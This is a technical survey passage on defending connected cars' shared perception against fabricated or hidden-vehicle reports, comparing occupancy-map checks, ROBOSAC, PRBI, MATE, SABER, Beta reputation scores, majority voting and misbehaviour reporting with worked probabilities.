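Other cars may have a view of the place that the receiver can't see. Zhang and colleagues designed a check in which vehicles pool that knowledge:

1. Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas, and broadcasts the result as an occupancy map.
2. The receiver adjusts all the maps to the same moment, using the measured motion of each object.
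3. It merges the maps. Where two of them conflict it marks the area as unknown, unless its own sensors cover that area.
4. It compares the merged map with the vehicles it has detected from everyone's shared data. A detected vehicle in free space may be an invention, and a solid object with no detected vehicle may be one that somebody is hiding.

The last step solves much of the problem with hidden vehicles, because an honest car's map now contradicts the false picture. In the paper's main result, the check detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent, but the breakdown by type of attack shows lower detection rates, of 81 to 84 percent. The check detected attacks that hid vehicles about as often as attacks that invented them, so hiding seems to be harder to notice only when no honest car has a view of the vehicle.

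Zhang and colleagues also drove three cars with lidar around Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and later applied the attacks to the recordings. In one scene, a car was turning right while the attacker's car stood on another road. A fake vehicle appeared in 76 percent of frames when the cars shared raw data, and the Baidu Apollo driving software stopped the turning car to let it pass. In another scene, the attack hid a vehicle approaching from behind a car that was pulling out of a parking space. The car detected the vehicle too late, and Apollo registered a collision. The occupancy check raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before every collision or hard stop, but in the right-turn scene this was possible only because the third car could see the spot where the fake vehicle appeared.

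Each map takes about 10 kilobytes. Sending ten a second would use 0.8 Mbit/s, nearly seven times as much as the object lists in the earlier capacity example, and a dozen cars would almost fill a 10 Mbit/s channel. The maps also have to describe the same moment. With realistic delays and a low false-alarm rate, the check found 60 percent of false vehicles and 40 percent of missing ones. Those rates fell to 35 and 15 percent when the receiver skipped the adjustment in step 2. Pedestrians caused more false alarms than cars, because a small error in a map is large compared with a person.

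Even a 3 percent false-alarm rate is high if fabrications are rare. If one in 10,000 reported objects is fabricated and the rate applies to each object, the receiver will get about 300 false alarms for every fabrication it catches. An alarm is therefore a good reason to treat that patch of road as unknown, but weak grounds for revoking the sender's certificate.

When reports conflict, the receiver should count only the cars that can see the area in question. If six cars are sharing data but only two can see the lane, only those two count. If one of them sends a false report, the vote is tied. Waiting is then sensible at a junction, but less clearly so on a motorway, where unnecessary braking is dangerous.

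### A roadside witness

Using a roadside sensor is the most expensive of these checks because somebody has to install and maintain it. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to also apply to systems in which roadside computers replace some of the vehicles.

Mounting a sensor high above the road shortens its blind spots but doesn't remove them. A camera on a pole of height H, at a distance d from a lorry of height h, can't see the roof of a car of height r until the car is

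d·(h − r) / (H − h)

beyond the lorry. With a 4-metre lorry 20 metres away and a car 1.5 metres high, the blind stretch is 25 metres long for a 6-metre pole and 12.5 metres for an 8-metre pole. A camera that looks along the lane from the other side of the junction would avoid the lorry altogether, so the installer's choice of corner may matter more than the height of the pole.

A roadside unit can also malfunction or be hacked, and then every car at the junction receives the same false report. The receiver should treat the unit as a single reliable source and still check its reports against those from the cars. In particular, a roadside report that a lane is clear shouldn't override a car's report of a vehicle there.

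### Looking for an honest pair

Sending occupancy maps adds to the radio load. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes ROBOSAC, a method that checks features without extra messages. The receiver first detects objects from its own data alone. It then picks a few senders at random, adds their data and detects objects again. If the two results largely agree, it uses that group's data. Otherwise it picks another group.

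With 2 liars among 6 senders, there are 15 possible pairs and 6 of them contain no liar. A random pair is therefore honest with probability 6/15 = 0.4. The chance that ten draws produce at least one honest pair is

1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

Finding an honest pair takes 2.5 draws on average. If the receiver never repeats a pair, it needs at most ten draws, because only nine pairs contain a liar.

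Using more senders gives the receiver more information, but honest groups become much rarer:

| Senders in the group | Chance that all are honest | Draws for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 2 | 40% | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 21 |
| 4 | 7% | 67 |

The formula in *Among Us* gives 8 draws for a pair instead of 10. It treats the two senders as independent choices, each honest with probability 2/3, although picking one honest sender leaves fewer honest senders for the second choice. This error seems to explain why, in two of Li and colleagues' tests, the receiver found an acceptable group within the calculated number of draws in only 89 and 86 percent of frames, against a target of 99 percent. An exact count predicts 87 and 86 percent.

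The time between lidar scans limits the number of draws. Each draw took 27 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card, and the lidar in the test data produced a scan every 200 milliseconds. Li and colleagues allowed up to seven draws per scan, which would find an honest pair 97 percent of the time in the example. If the lidar produced a scan every 100 milliseconds, there would be time for only three draws, and the success rate would drop to 78 percent. An attacker who slowed the processing would lower the success rate further.

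If no group passes, the receiver uses only its own sensors. This protects it from false reports, but at the junction it would also lose the report of the oncoming car.

ROBOSAC worked well against the attacks it was designed for. When one of five senders sent false data, a receiver that accepted data from all five had an average precision of 39.7, compared with 63.5 when it used only its own data. ROBOSAC, using groups of three, raised average precision to 77.3, close to the 78.0 that three senders known to be honest would have given.

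But the receiver only infers that a group is honest from how little the group's data changes the picture. That is a reasonable test if a lie adds dozens of false vehicles, but a smaller lie can pass it. Suppose the turning car detects 20 vehicles by itself. If an honest pair adds 5 that were out of its view, 20 of the 25 vehicles match, or 80 percent. If a dishonest pair adds one invented vehicle, 20 of 21 match, or 95 percent, so the dishonest pair scores higher. Li and colleagues acknowledged that subtle changes might get past their method, though they knew of no such attacks at the time.

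### Checking against the previous moment

ROBOSAC also assumes that the receiver's own data is sound. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and compares each new picture with the last one that passed the test, since traffic changes little in a fraction of a second. In tests on the simulated dataset V2X-Sim, described in the paper's supplement, consecutive pictures had a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an attack, but rarely more than 0.3 under attack.

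Their method, PRBI, splits the vehicles into two groups whenever the picture changes suspiciously, and tests each group's combined data against the earlier picture. It counts how often each vehicle belongs to a group that passes. If *k* vehicles are lying and the groups are random, a group contains no liar about 1/2ᵏ of the time. The receiver can therefore estimate the number of liars from the share of checks passed, η:

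k ≈ log₂(1/η).

If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two liars, and the receiver excludes the two vehicles with the worst records. In a trial with five vehicles, two liars and random groups, the share of checks that passed settled at 0.258 after 29 frames. PRBI puts the most suspicious vehicles together in later groups, which makes those groups less random. Until its estimate settles, it uses only vehicles that have passed at least once.

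PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, a figure that doesn't grow with the number of vehicles as it does in many other methods. The method restored detection precision to between 79.4 and 86.9 percent of its level before the attack.

The method assumes that the first picture is entirely correct. If an attacker is already active when the receiver starts, the receiver will judge everyone else against a false picture. Like ROBOSAC, PRBI also has trouble detecting small lies. Yu and colleagues model an attacker who tries to cause as much total error as possible, but one invented vehicle among 20 real ones would leave the similarity at about 0.95, which is higher than usual for data from honest senders.

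### Attacks that change less

Later attacks have exploited this weakness. *From Threat to Trust*, by Wang, Muller and colleagues, noted that earlier defences could detect invented objects but that hidden ones remained a serious threat. It presented SOMBRA, an attack that hides objects, and LUCIA, a defence against it. LUCIA gives a sender a lower score the more its features differ from everyone else's, and low-scoring senders have less influence. Another defence, MADE, examines how the combined data changes when the receiver leaves one sender out.

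*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences in simulated scenes. The paper's new attack puts false vehicles where the honest cars' combined view is weakest. The table gives the percentage of attacks that two of the defences stopped.

| Attack | ROBOSAC | Occupancy check |
|---|---|---|
| Many false objects at once | 100 | 100 |
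| One invented vehicle, earlier attack | 12.0 | 83.5 |
| One invented vehicle, new attack | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| One hidden vehicle, earlier attack | 14.2 | 90.1 |
| One hidden vehicle, new attack | 12.2 | 78.2 |

Tao and colleagues describe this as reducing the defences' success by up to 62 percent. That figure is the relative fall from 83.5 to 32.0, and it applies only to the occupancy check against invented vehicles. ROBOSAC's success could not fall much because it already missed most attacks that changed a single vehicle.

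The occupancy check worked better against hiding real vehicles than against inventing fake ones, probably because an attacker can choose where to invent a vehicle but has to hide a real one wherever it is. A dishonest participant can also use the maps that the check relies on to find areas nobody can see. Sending less detailed maps might make this harder, but it would also weaken the check.

A false object placed in a blind spot, where nobody can refute it, will often be too far from the victim to matter, at least in traffic with several connected cars. In the simulated scenes from 2023, honest cars' maps covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9 percent within 10 metres. The attack in *Pretend Benign* (Lin, 2025) bypassed the leading defences, but in a typical example the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim.

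### Half a metre at a time

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied an attack using false data that doesn't rely on a blind spot. The data shifts the apparent position of a real, visible vehicle by no more than half a metre in each frame. Over several frames, a car in the next lane seems to drift towards the receiver's lane, and the receiver's software predicts that it will cut in. The same method can make an obstacle in the lane seem to be outside it.

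The occupancy check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, to allow for accidental errors. An invented car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide conflicts with 8.1 square metres of free road, which exceeds the limit. Moving a real car of that size half a metre sideways creates a conflict of only 2.25 square metres, so the check ignores it. A lower limit would catch the shift but would also flag many cars with small accidental position errors.

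Zhang, Zhang and Mao set each defence to raise false alarms in 5 percent of clean cases, so random alarms at that rate would also catch 5 percent of attacks. LUCIA and MADE caught between 4 and 9 percent of attacks, and the occupancy check caught between 5 and 13 percent. LUCIA's average score for the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, because each score is an average over about 140,000 locations and the attack changed very few of them.

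In simulated driving, the attack made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. In 4 of 10 other runs, it delayed the victim's braking for a real obstacle, cutting the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

Their proposed defence, PoseGuard, concentrates on the few vehicles that could affect the receiver's next move. For each one, it checks whether the shared data has changed the vehicle's position. If so, it compares the senders' features only in the small area around that vehicle. It caught 58 to 84 percent of these attacks in simulated data. LUCIA also compares features, so the improvement comes mainly from limiting the comparison to these small areas. *The Latent Guardian* argues for checking features because comparisons of detected objects miss stealthy attacks and raise too many false alarms, but checking features may not help much if the method averages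 over the whole scene.

### Defences tuned to known attacks

PoseGuard works largely because the strongest version of the attack leaves unusually large values in the features. In single-frame tests, a weaker version without these values moved the vehicle in 42 to 68 percent of simulated cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of those attacks. An attacker who accepted more failures could therefore usually evade it. As with CARLO, the detection rate for one attack is of little use in predicting the rate for another.

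An attacker can also make a defence reject honest vehicles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that makes an honest vehicle disagree with its neighbours, so that the receiver blames that vehicle and discards its data. If the vehicle had the best view of a hazard, the defence would hide the hazard from the receiver. Methods such as MATE and SABER accumulate evidence about a sender over many frames. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests these methods on attackers that falsify only one to three objects.

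Colluding senders weaken the checks in different ways. Adding a second attacker reduced the detection rate of the 2023 occupancy check by about 5 percent. In ROBOSAC, liars gain nothing by agreeing with each other, since the receiver compares every group with its own data, but more liars make an honest group harder to find. If one device posed as 20 cars alongside 4 honest ones, a random pair would be honest 2 percent of the time, and the receiver would need 210 draws for a 99 percent chance of finding an honest pair.

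### Simulated and real traffic

Most of these results come from simulated traffic, where every car has an accurate position and its sensors behave as modelled. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also used V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. PoseGuard's detection rate against the gradual attack fell to between 49 and 53 percent. In the single-frame tests, which used shifts of up to 2 metres, the occupancy check caught 21.5 percent of attacks, compared with 50.3 percent for the same fusion system in simulation. Real occupancy maps often disagreed even without an attack, so the false reports stood out less.

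The attack also did worse on real data, bringing the victim's predicted distance from the other vehicle below 3 metres in 7 to 11 percent of cases, compared with 19 to 50 percent in simulation. Real traffic seems to be harder for both sides, and the simulated figures are better for ranking methods than for estimating the risk on a particular road. The tests also used academic software, and carmakers may have undisclosed defences.

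### When only one car can see

The turning car can't verify the third car's report if no other car can see the lane. An invented car that moves normally is physically plausible, the turning car's sensors can't reach the spot, and no other map covers it. ROBOSAC and PRBI can compare the third car's data with other views of the scene, but none of those includes the lane.

Single witnesses will be common as long as few cars have the equipment. Suppose four other cars have a view of the lane and each has a 25 percent chance of being connected. At least one connected car would see the lane 68 percent of the time, but in 62 percent of those cases only one would. If half of all cars were connected, the share of cases with a single witness would fall to 27 percent.

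The turning car should still wait if only one sender reports a vehicle, but it should not pull out just because one sender reports an empty lane. Under this rule, a dishonest sender could hold the car up by repeatedly reporting vehicles that don't exist, so the car also needs a way to proceed without relying on these reports, such as creeping forward until its own sensors can see past the lorry.

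## Scoring a sender's reliability over time

Other cars may be unable to check what the third car reports about the hidden lane, but they can see much of what it reports elsewhere. The turning car can count how often those other reports are right and use that record to decide how much to rely on the third car.

### Counting right and wrong reports

The most common way to keep such a record comes from online marketplaces. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, count the *r* times that a participant behaved well and the *s* times that it didn't. For a car, *r* would be the reports that other evidence supports and *s* the reports that it contradicts. The receiver adds one to each count and takes the share of agreements:

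score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A sender that nobody has checked scores 1/2. After seven agreements and one contradiction, it scores 8/10. Both scores include two added observations, one agreement and one contradiction, which statisticians call the prior. The prior stops one correct report from producing a perfect score, and it matters less as real evidence accumulates.

The counts also define a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible level of reliability is, and the score is its mean. After one agreement and one contradiction, the score is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22. After 100 of each, the score is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.035.

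This arithmetic treats every report as separate evidence. Ten reports of the same parked lorry within a second are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, so a receiver that counts them all will overestimate the certainty of its score.

Old evidence can also make a score misleading. Suppose a sender is right 1,000 times and then lies in every report. Its score doesn't fall below 0.5 until it has told more than 1,000 lies. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old counts of correct and incorrect reports by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new observation. With λ = 0.95, the two counts together can never exceed 1/(1 − λ) = 20, and the same sender drops below 0.5 after 14 lies. At ten reports a second, that takes 1.4 seconds instead of 100. But the score also becomes less stable, and three honest mistakes in a row lower it from 0.95 to 0.82.

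### Keeping "unknown" apart from "unreliable"

A new sender and a sender that is wrong half the time both score 0.5. Subjective logic, which *PaTAS* (2025) applies to neural networks, separates them by splitting the record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The three always add up to 1. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives the Beta score again.

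| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports checked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 right, 50 wrong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 90 right, 10 wrong | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

A receiver might look for more evidence about the newcomer but stop relying on the sender that is often wrong. IRT SystemX's announcement *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) describes a French project that used subjective logic, among other methods, to detect false V2X data on a real car, but it gives no detection rates.

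Subjective logic also has a rule for second-hand opinions. Suppose a fourth car has checked 100 of the third car's reports and sends the turning car the opinion in the table's last row. The turning car has checked eight of the fourth car's reports and found them all right, so its belief in the fourth car is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. Under the rule in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), the turning car multiplies the fourth car's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and counts the remainder as uncertainty. Its belief in the third car is then 0.71, compared with the fourth car's 0.88, and its score for the third car is 0.81.

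If the fourth car had always been wrong, the turning car's belief in it would be 0 and the recommendation would become pure uncertainty. This is sensible because praise from an unreliable car doesn't show that the praised car is bad. But the rule assumes that a car that detects vehicles accurately also recommends other cars honestly. A dishonest car might report every vehicle correctly and lie only about how reliable its neighbours are, so a receiver could keep a separate score for recommendations. The receiver also has to avoid counting one recommendation twice when two cars pass it on.

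### One lie among many truths

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Two of the sellers had built good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales, and could then use those ratings to attempt one large fraud.

A car can do the same within a second, by telling the truth about everything except one vehicle. Suppose it reports 10 objects in each of 10 frames, where a frame is one complete reading of the scene. It reports nine objects correctly every time and one falsely every time, which makes 90 agreements and 10 contradictions. Its score is

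(90 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 91/102 ≈ 0.89.

If the receiver keeps a separate score for the false object, that score is

(0 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/12 ≈ 0.08.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* calls this evidence dilution. Watching the sender for longer doesn't help, because the pooled score approaches 0.9 as true and false reports accumulate. The sender can also raise its score by reporting more harmless objects. With 49 true objects and one false one, the sender would score 0.98 after ten frames.

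Penalising contradictions more heavily seems an obvious remedy. If each one counts nine times, the liar's pooled score drops to 0.5. But so does the score of an honest car that gets each of its ten objects wrong once, because that car also has 90 agreements and 10 contradictions. Only the separate scores tell the two apart:

| Pattern of errors | Pooled score | Lowest score for any object |
|---|---|---|
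| One object wrong in all ten frames | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Each of ten objects wrong in one frame | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Another partial remedy is to give important reports more weight. Jøsang and Ismail suggested weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that nobody could earn a good rating through trivial sales. If the nine true objects are parked cars that matter a tenth as much as the false one, the liar's score falls to 10/21, or 0.48. But the receiver has to decide which objects matter, and may decide wrongly.

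### MATE

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) uses Beta scores to protect shared perception. In MATE, a central computer collects each participant's object list and field of view. It keeps a score for each sender and each object.

Object scores and sender scores depend on each other. When a sender reports an object, the object's score rises, and it rises more if the sender has a good score. The sender's score then rises or falls depending on how credible the object is. If a sender should have been able to see an object but didn't report it, the object's score falls, and the sender's score also falls if the object is otherwise credible. Contradictions count more than agreements, so senders lose trust faster than they gain it.

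MATE then uses the sender's score to set how far a report can move an estimated position. In the earlier fusion example, another car's report moved the turning car's estimate from 50 to 52.4 metres, 80 percent of the way to the reported 53. Multiplying that 80 percent by a trust score of 0.89 gives an estimate of 52.1 metres, while a score of 0.08 gives 50.2 metres. Weighting works well for positions, but whether to brake for a vehicle that may not exist is a yes-or-no decision, so MATE also flags objects whose scores are too low. It keeps these objects in memory so it can keep scoring the senders that reported them.

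Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE with four participants at simulated junctions. When one participant reported false stationary objects, MATE removed 94 percent of the error that the attack had added to the combined picture. When two reported false moving objects, it removed 76 percent on average. MATE also quickly identified a participant that hid just two vehicles.

### Separate scores for each object

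*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* presents SABER, which keeps MATE's general scores and adds a second level. When a sender repeatedly contradicts the others about the same nearby object, SABER opens a separate Beta score for that sender and object. The sender's lowest score then limits overall trust in that sender, so nine correct objects can't compensate for the false one.

The extra level relies on honest errors being brief or distant. In the simulated data used in the tests, most honest errors were brief and most false detections were more than 50 metres away. A car whose camera always mistakes the same hedge for a vehicle would still appear to be lying, although ignoring its report of the hedge would be right either way.

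*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* compares SABER with MATE in scenes with three to five cars, one of them an attacker. Every car behaved honestly for ten frames, then the attacker lied for the next ten. The table gives the results when the cars shared object lists and the attacker lied about one object.

| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest senders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
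| Invented object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Invented object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |
| Hidden object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hidden object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |

When attackers reported invented objects, MATE flagged the attackers hardly more often than honest senders. An invented object has no history, and the attacker's own reports make it look more credible. Doubling MATE's penalty for contradictions raised detection to 23 percent, but it also raised the share of honest senders flagged to 19 percent. Quadrupling the penalty raised these figures to 36 and 32 percent, roughly what one would expect when scores are pooled.

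MATE detected more attackers that hid an object than SABER did, partly because of the threshold. MATE had already flagged 23 percent of honest senders before those attacks began, compared with 1.5 percent for SABER. Measuring how often a random honest sender scores higher than a random attacker compares the methods without relying on one threshold. For hidden objects, this happened 94 percent of the time with MATE and 98 percent with SABER. For invented objects, it happened 53 percent of the time with MATE, barely better than random guessing, and 96 percent with SABER.

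SABER's advantage was smaller when cars shared features and the attacker used a weaker method of hiding an object. SABER flagged 49 percent of those attackers and 1.3 percent of honest senders, while MATE flagged 77 percent of the attackers and 26 percent of honest senders. About a third of these attacks failed to hide anything, so some of the unflagged attackers had done no damage.

The perfect result for invented objects also depends on favourable conditions. At least two honest cars could see every spot where the attacker placed an object. The tests used simulated data. They also reset all scores every 30 frames, so they measure how quickly a receiver can catch an attacker over a few seconds, not how well a long-term reputation predicts behaviour.

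### Why a sender can't be its own witness

SABER scores each sender only against what the others report. When a sender's own reports also counted, detection fell from 90.3 to 5.5 percent for hidden objects and from 100 to 0 percent for invented ones.

A small example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a liar reports an invented vehicle for ten frames while one honest car reports nothing there. Judged by the honest car alone, the vehicle's score is 1/12. If the liar's ten reports count too, the score is 11/22, or 0.5. SABER multiplies each piece of evidence by

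|2q − 1|,

where *q* is the object's score. That factor is 0.83 when the liar's reports don't count and 0 when they do, so the contradiction disappears.

Some of the measured drop occurred because the threshold stayed at 0.1 although the change shifted everyone's scores. But even after the researchers chose a better threshold, the altered version flagged more honest senders than SABER did at a detection rate of at least 90 percent. Pooling the evidence from all the suspicious objects lowered detection less at the original threshold, to 69 percent for hidden objects and 75 percent for invented ones. If a designer can make only one of the two changes, excluding the sender's own testimony seems more urgent.

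The idea is older than SABER. *TruPercept* (2019) excluded the sender from scoring its own detections and gave more weight to other vehicles with a better view of the object.

### Thresholds and honest witnesses

A suitable threshold depends on the scoring method and the rate of forgetting. The tests flagged senders that scored below 0.8 with MATE and below 0.1 with SABER. With λ = 0.95, the score of a sender that always lies levels off at 1/22, about 0.045, so a threshold of 0.04 would never exclude it.

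Excluding an honest sender can be as harmful as a sensor fault. Suppose 1,000 hidden cars approach the junction, and an honest third car misses 50 of them. If the turning car wrongly excludes the third car 3.5 percent of the time, as SABER did in the hidden-object test, it loses another 33 reports. At MATE's rate of 14.5 percent, it loses another 138 and gets no report of 188 hidden cars in total.

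MATE's higher detection rate could still outweigh the harm of excluding more honest senders if enough senders were lying. If keeping one liar does 100 times as much harm as excluding one honest sender, then on the figures for hidden objects, MATE is the better choice only when more than about 1.6 percent of senders are lying. Nobody has published a reliable figure for real traffic, but the share is probably far lower most of the time, though it could be much higher at a junction that an attacker has chosen.

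A receiver can reduce the harm from misjudging a sender by not excluding it completely. If the third car has a low score, the turning car could disregard its reports that the lane is clear but still take more care in response to its warnings. The turning car would then treat the lane as unknown and creep forward, so misjudging the third car would cause a delay rather than a collision. This protection is especially important because an attacker can try to make an honest car look dishonest.

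### Newcomers and second chances

A newcomer's starting score has to be low enough that a liar gains little by taking a new name. Jøsang and Ismail observed that sellers could erase bad feedback by changing names. This is easy in V2X, because cars change pseudonyms for privacy and one car may hold 20 valid certificates. If a receiver takes ten frames to expose a liar, a device with 20 certificates could lie for about 20 seconds in total. The receiver could transfer the old score when a new pseudonym continues the same path, but a stranger could track the car by the same method.

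If everyone starts with a very low score, however, an honest car might be gone before it has earned any influence, because cars often meet for only a few seconds. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest starting unknown participants with a very uncertain score and placing a few highly trusted ones among them. A city might give its own roadside sensor a prior of 18 agreements and 2 contradictions, for a score of 0.9. But if someone hacked the sensor, it would lose trust slowly. Ten contradictions would lower its score only to 0.6, whereas they would lower an ordinary newcomer's from 0.5 to 0.08.

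A sender's score also needs to be able to recover, because owners repair cameras and fog lifts. One of MATE's options moves every score gradually towards its starting value, but this lets a liar recover by staying silent. Suppose a liar's record, including the prior, is one agreement and 11 contradictions, and the receiver removes a tenth of the remaining difference from the starting values each second. If the liar sends nothing, its score rises from 0.08 to 0.18 after 10 seconds and 0.41 after 30.

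SABER's scores drift back too, but its extra scrutiny of a sender ends only after the sender has agreed with the others about the object for a sustained period. That is a better basis for restoring trust, but the receiver has to keep collecting reports from a sender it doesn't rely on, and other cars have to be able to confirm them.

### Brief lies and changing targets

SABER needs several frames to gather enough evidence against a sender. It caught only 1.2 percent of attackers that invented an object for 5 frames, compared with 27 percent after 7 frames and 100 percent after 10. It caught 75 percent of attackers that hid an object for 5 frames.

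The delay comes from the screening step, which keeps a running total for each sender and object. A suspicious frame adds ln(p₁/p₀) to the total, and a normal frame adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. Here p₀ is the usual rate of suspicious frames and p₁ is the higher rate the receiver is meant to detect. The total never falls below zero. If p₀ is 5 percent and p₁ is 50 percent, a suspicious frame adds 2.30 and a normal one subtracts 0.64. With a limit of 12, the receiver opens a separate score after six suspicious frames in a row.

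An attacker who lied in every fifth frame would never reach that limit, because the four normal frames in between would return the total to zero. But the false vehicle would flicker, and the receiver's tracking software might discard it. Tracking also gives some protection when a sender briefly omits a real vehicle that the receiver is already following. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* cites a tracker that drops an established vehicle only after 60 missed detections in a row, or 2 seconds at its frame rate. But at the junction, the oncoming car may have no established track, and a false report lasting half a second could come just as the turning car decides to go.

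A sender can also avoid a low score by changing targets. If it lies about each of ten objects for one frame, its errors follow the second pattern in the table of errors, and its lowest score is 0.83. An honest sender that makes occasional mistakes looks the same. Pooled scores would eventually fall if the lies became frequent, so a receiver should keep both kinds of score, as SABER does. Neither kind protects much against a single well-timed lie.

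### How many liars a group can tolerate

Suppose *n* witnesses report whether a car is in the lane, and *f* of them lie. Assume that all of them can see the lane, that the honest ones are always right, that the liars can coordinate, and that the receiver has no other evidence about the lane or the witnesses. A majority vote then gives the right answer whenever

n ≥ 2f + 1,

so that honest witnesses outnumber liars. No other method can guarantee the right answer with fewer honest witnesses.

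When two of four witnesses lie, no method can always tell from their reports whether there is a car in the lane. If there is a car, the two honest witnesses report it and the two liars deny it. If the lane is empty and the two witnesses reporting a car are the liars, the receiver gets the same four reports. Any method gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The same argument works for any group in which at least half the witnesses lie.

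MATE coped with two attackers among four participants. This doesn't contradict the result, because the attackers probably invented different objects, so each false object had only one supporter. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to detect.

Honest witnesses also make mistakes, so a majority vote can tolerate fewer liars. If five witnesses are all honest and each is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. With one liar among the five, that falls to 98.6 percent, and with two, to 86 percent.

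Knowing how reliable each witness is can help the group tolerate more wrong reports. If witnesses make independent errors and the receiver knows that a witness is right with probability *p*, the correct weight for that witness's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)). A roadside sensor that is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, which outweighs two cars that are right 80 percent of the time, at 1.39 each. But eight cars that are right only 60 percent of the time can outvote the sensor, with a combined weight of 3.24. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) notes that a majority of low-trust agents can challenge even a misbehaving agent with a high reputation. This helps when the roadside sensor is sending false reports, but it also means that one device with eight certificates could pose as eight cars and outvote an accurate sensor.

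A tie can occur with just one honest witness and one liar. In the example with the invented vehicle, the liar scores 1/12 because the honest car doesn't report the vehicle. But the honest car also scores 1/12, because the liar's reports make the vehicle look real and the honest car appears to have missed it. Excluding a sender's own reports when scoring it can't separate the two, though different past records or a third witness might. In a case study by Zhang, Nashashibi and Ben-Jemaa (2022), one vehicle left a car out of its report at a junction where a building blocked the receiver's view, and two others reported it. Combining their opinions using subjective logic identified the vehicle that had left it out.

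When only the third car can see an object, the turning car has no other report to compare with the third car's. It can judge that report only by the third car's record on other objects, which a careful liar would keep accurate.

### Reporting to a central authority

A central authority that collects reports from many cars can build a longer record of one car's behaviour than a car that passes it once can. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023) specifies how vehicles and roadside units report what they detect to a Misbehaviour Authority. ETSI issued a new edition in January 2026. The American equivalent is SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024).

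A European report contains the time, the place where the reporting station last observed a message before deciding to report, and details that depend on the application. The station signs and encrypts the report, and under ETSI's format the signature is valid only if the station's certificate has the right permission. The authority can then investigate and, if necessary, ask for the accused car's certificates to be revoked.

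Revocation isn't always the right response to misbehaviour, because the industry association 5GAA (2022) counts inadvertent errors as misbehaviour too. If a car's camera has slipped out of alignment, for example, it makes more sense to tell the owner it needs repair than to ban the car. 5GAA also expects cars to pass on only some of the anomalies they detect.

Even honest cars would sometimes be accused. Suppose a car meets 1,000 others a day and each wrongly flags it 0.6 percent of the time, which was SABER's rate before the invented-object attacks began. If every flag led to a report, the authority would receive an average of six accusations a day against that car. If the errors were independent, about five honest cars in a million would get 20 or more on any given day, so 20 might seem a reasonable threshold for action.

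But one device with 20 certificates could supply all 20 accusations. The authority therefore has to count accusing cars rather than certificates, which means asking the organisations that issued the pseudonyms which ones belong to the same car. This weakens the accusers' privacy, and their reports also reveal where they were and when. Attackers with several real cars could still work together to accuse an honest one, or flood the authority with so many reports that it overlooks the true ones.

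Requiring the accused car's signed messages as evidence would prevent some of this abuse. An accuser can't forge another car's signature, so it can't invent an impossible speed or a pair of contradictory reports. But it can still lie about what its own sensors detected. If the accused car reported an empty lane and the accuser claims to have seen a vehicle there, the signed message proves only what the accused car reported. The authority needs independent witnesses to decide which car was wrong. It should also score accusers, so that cars with a history of unfounded accusations carry less weight.

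## Warning people so that they respond to real hazards

A car can keep a separate trust score for every sender, but its driver usually gets the same chime and symbol whether the report came from another car, a roadside camera or the car's own radar. The driver then has a second or two to decide whether to brake, and that decision depends partly on how often earlier warnings were correct.

### How many alarms are true

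Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe encounters. In 100,000 encounters, the detector catches 95 of the 100 hazards and raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe encounters. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9 percent. The share was 28 percent in the left-turn example, where hazards were 20 times as common.

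A second, independent detector of the same quality changes the picture:

| Detectors raising an alarm | Hazards | Safe encounters | Share that are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Only one | 9.5 | 1,978 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 97,912 | about 1 in 390,000 |

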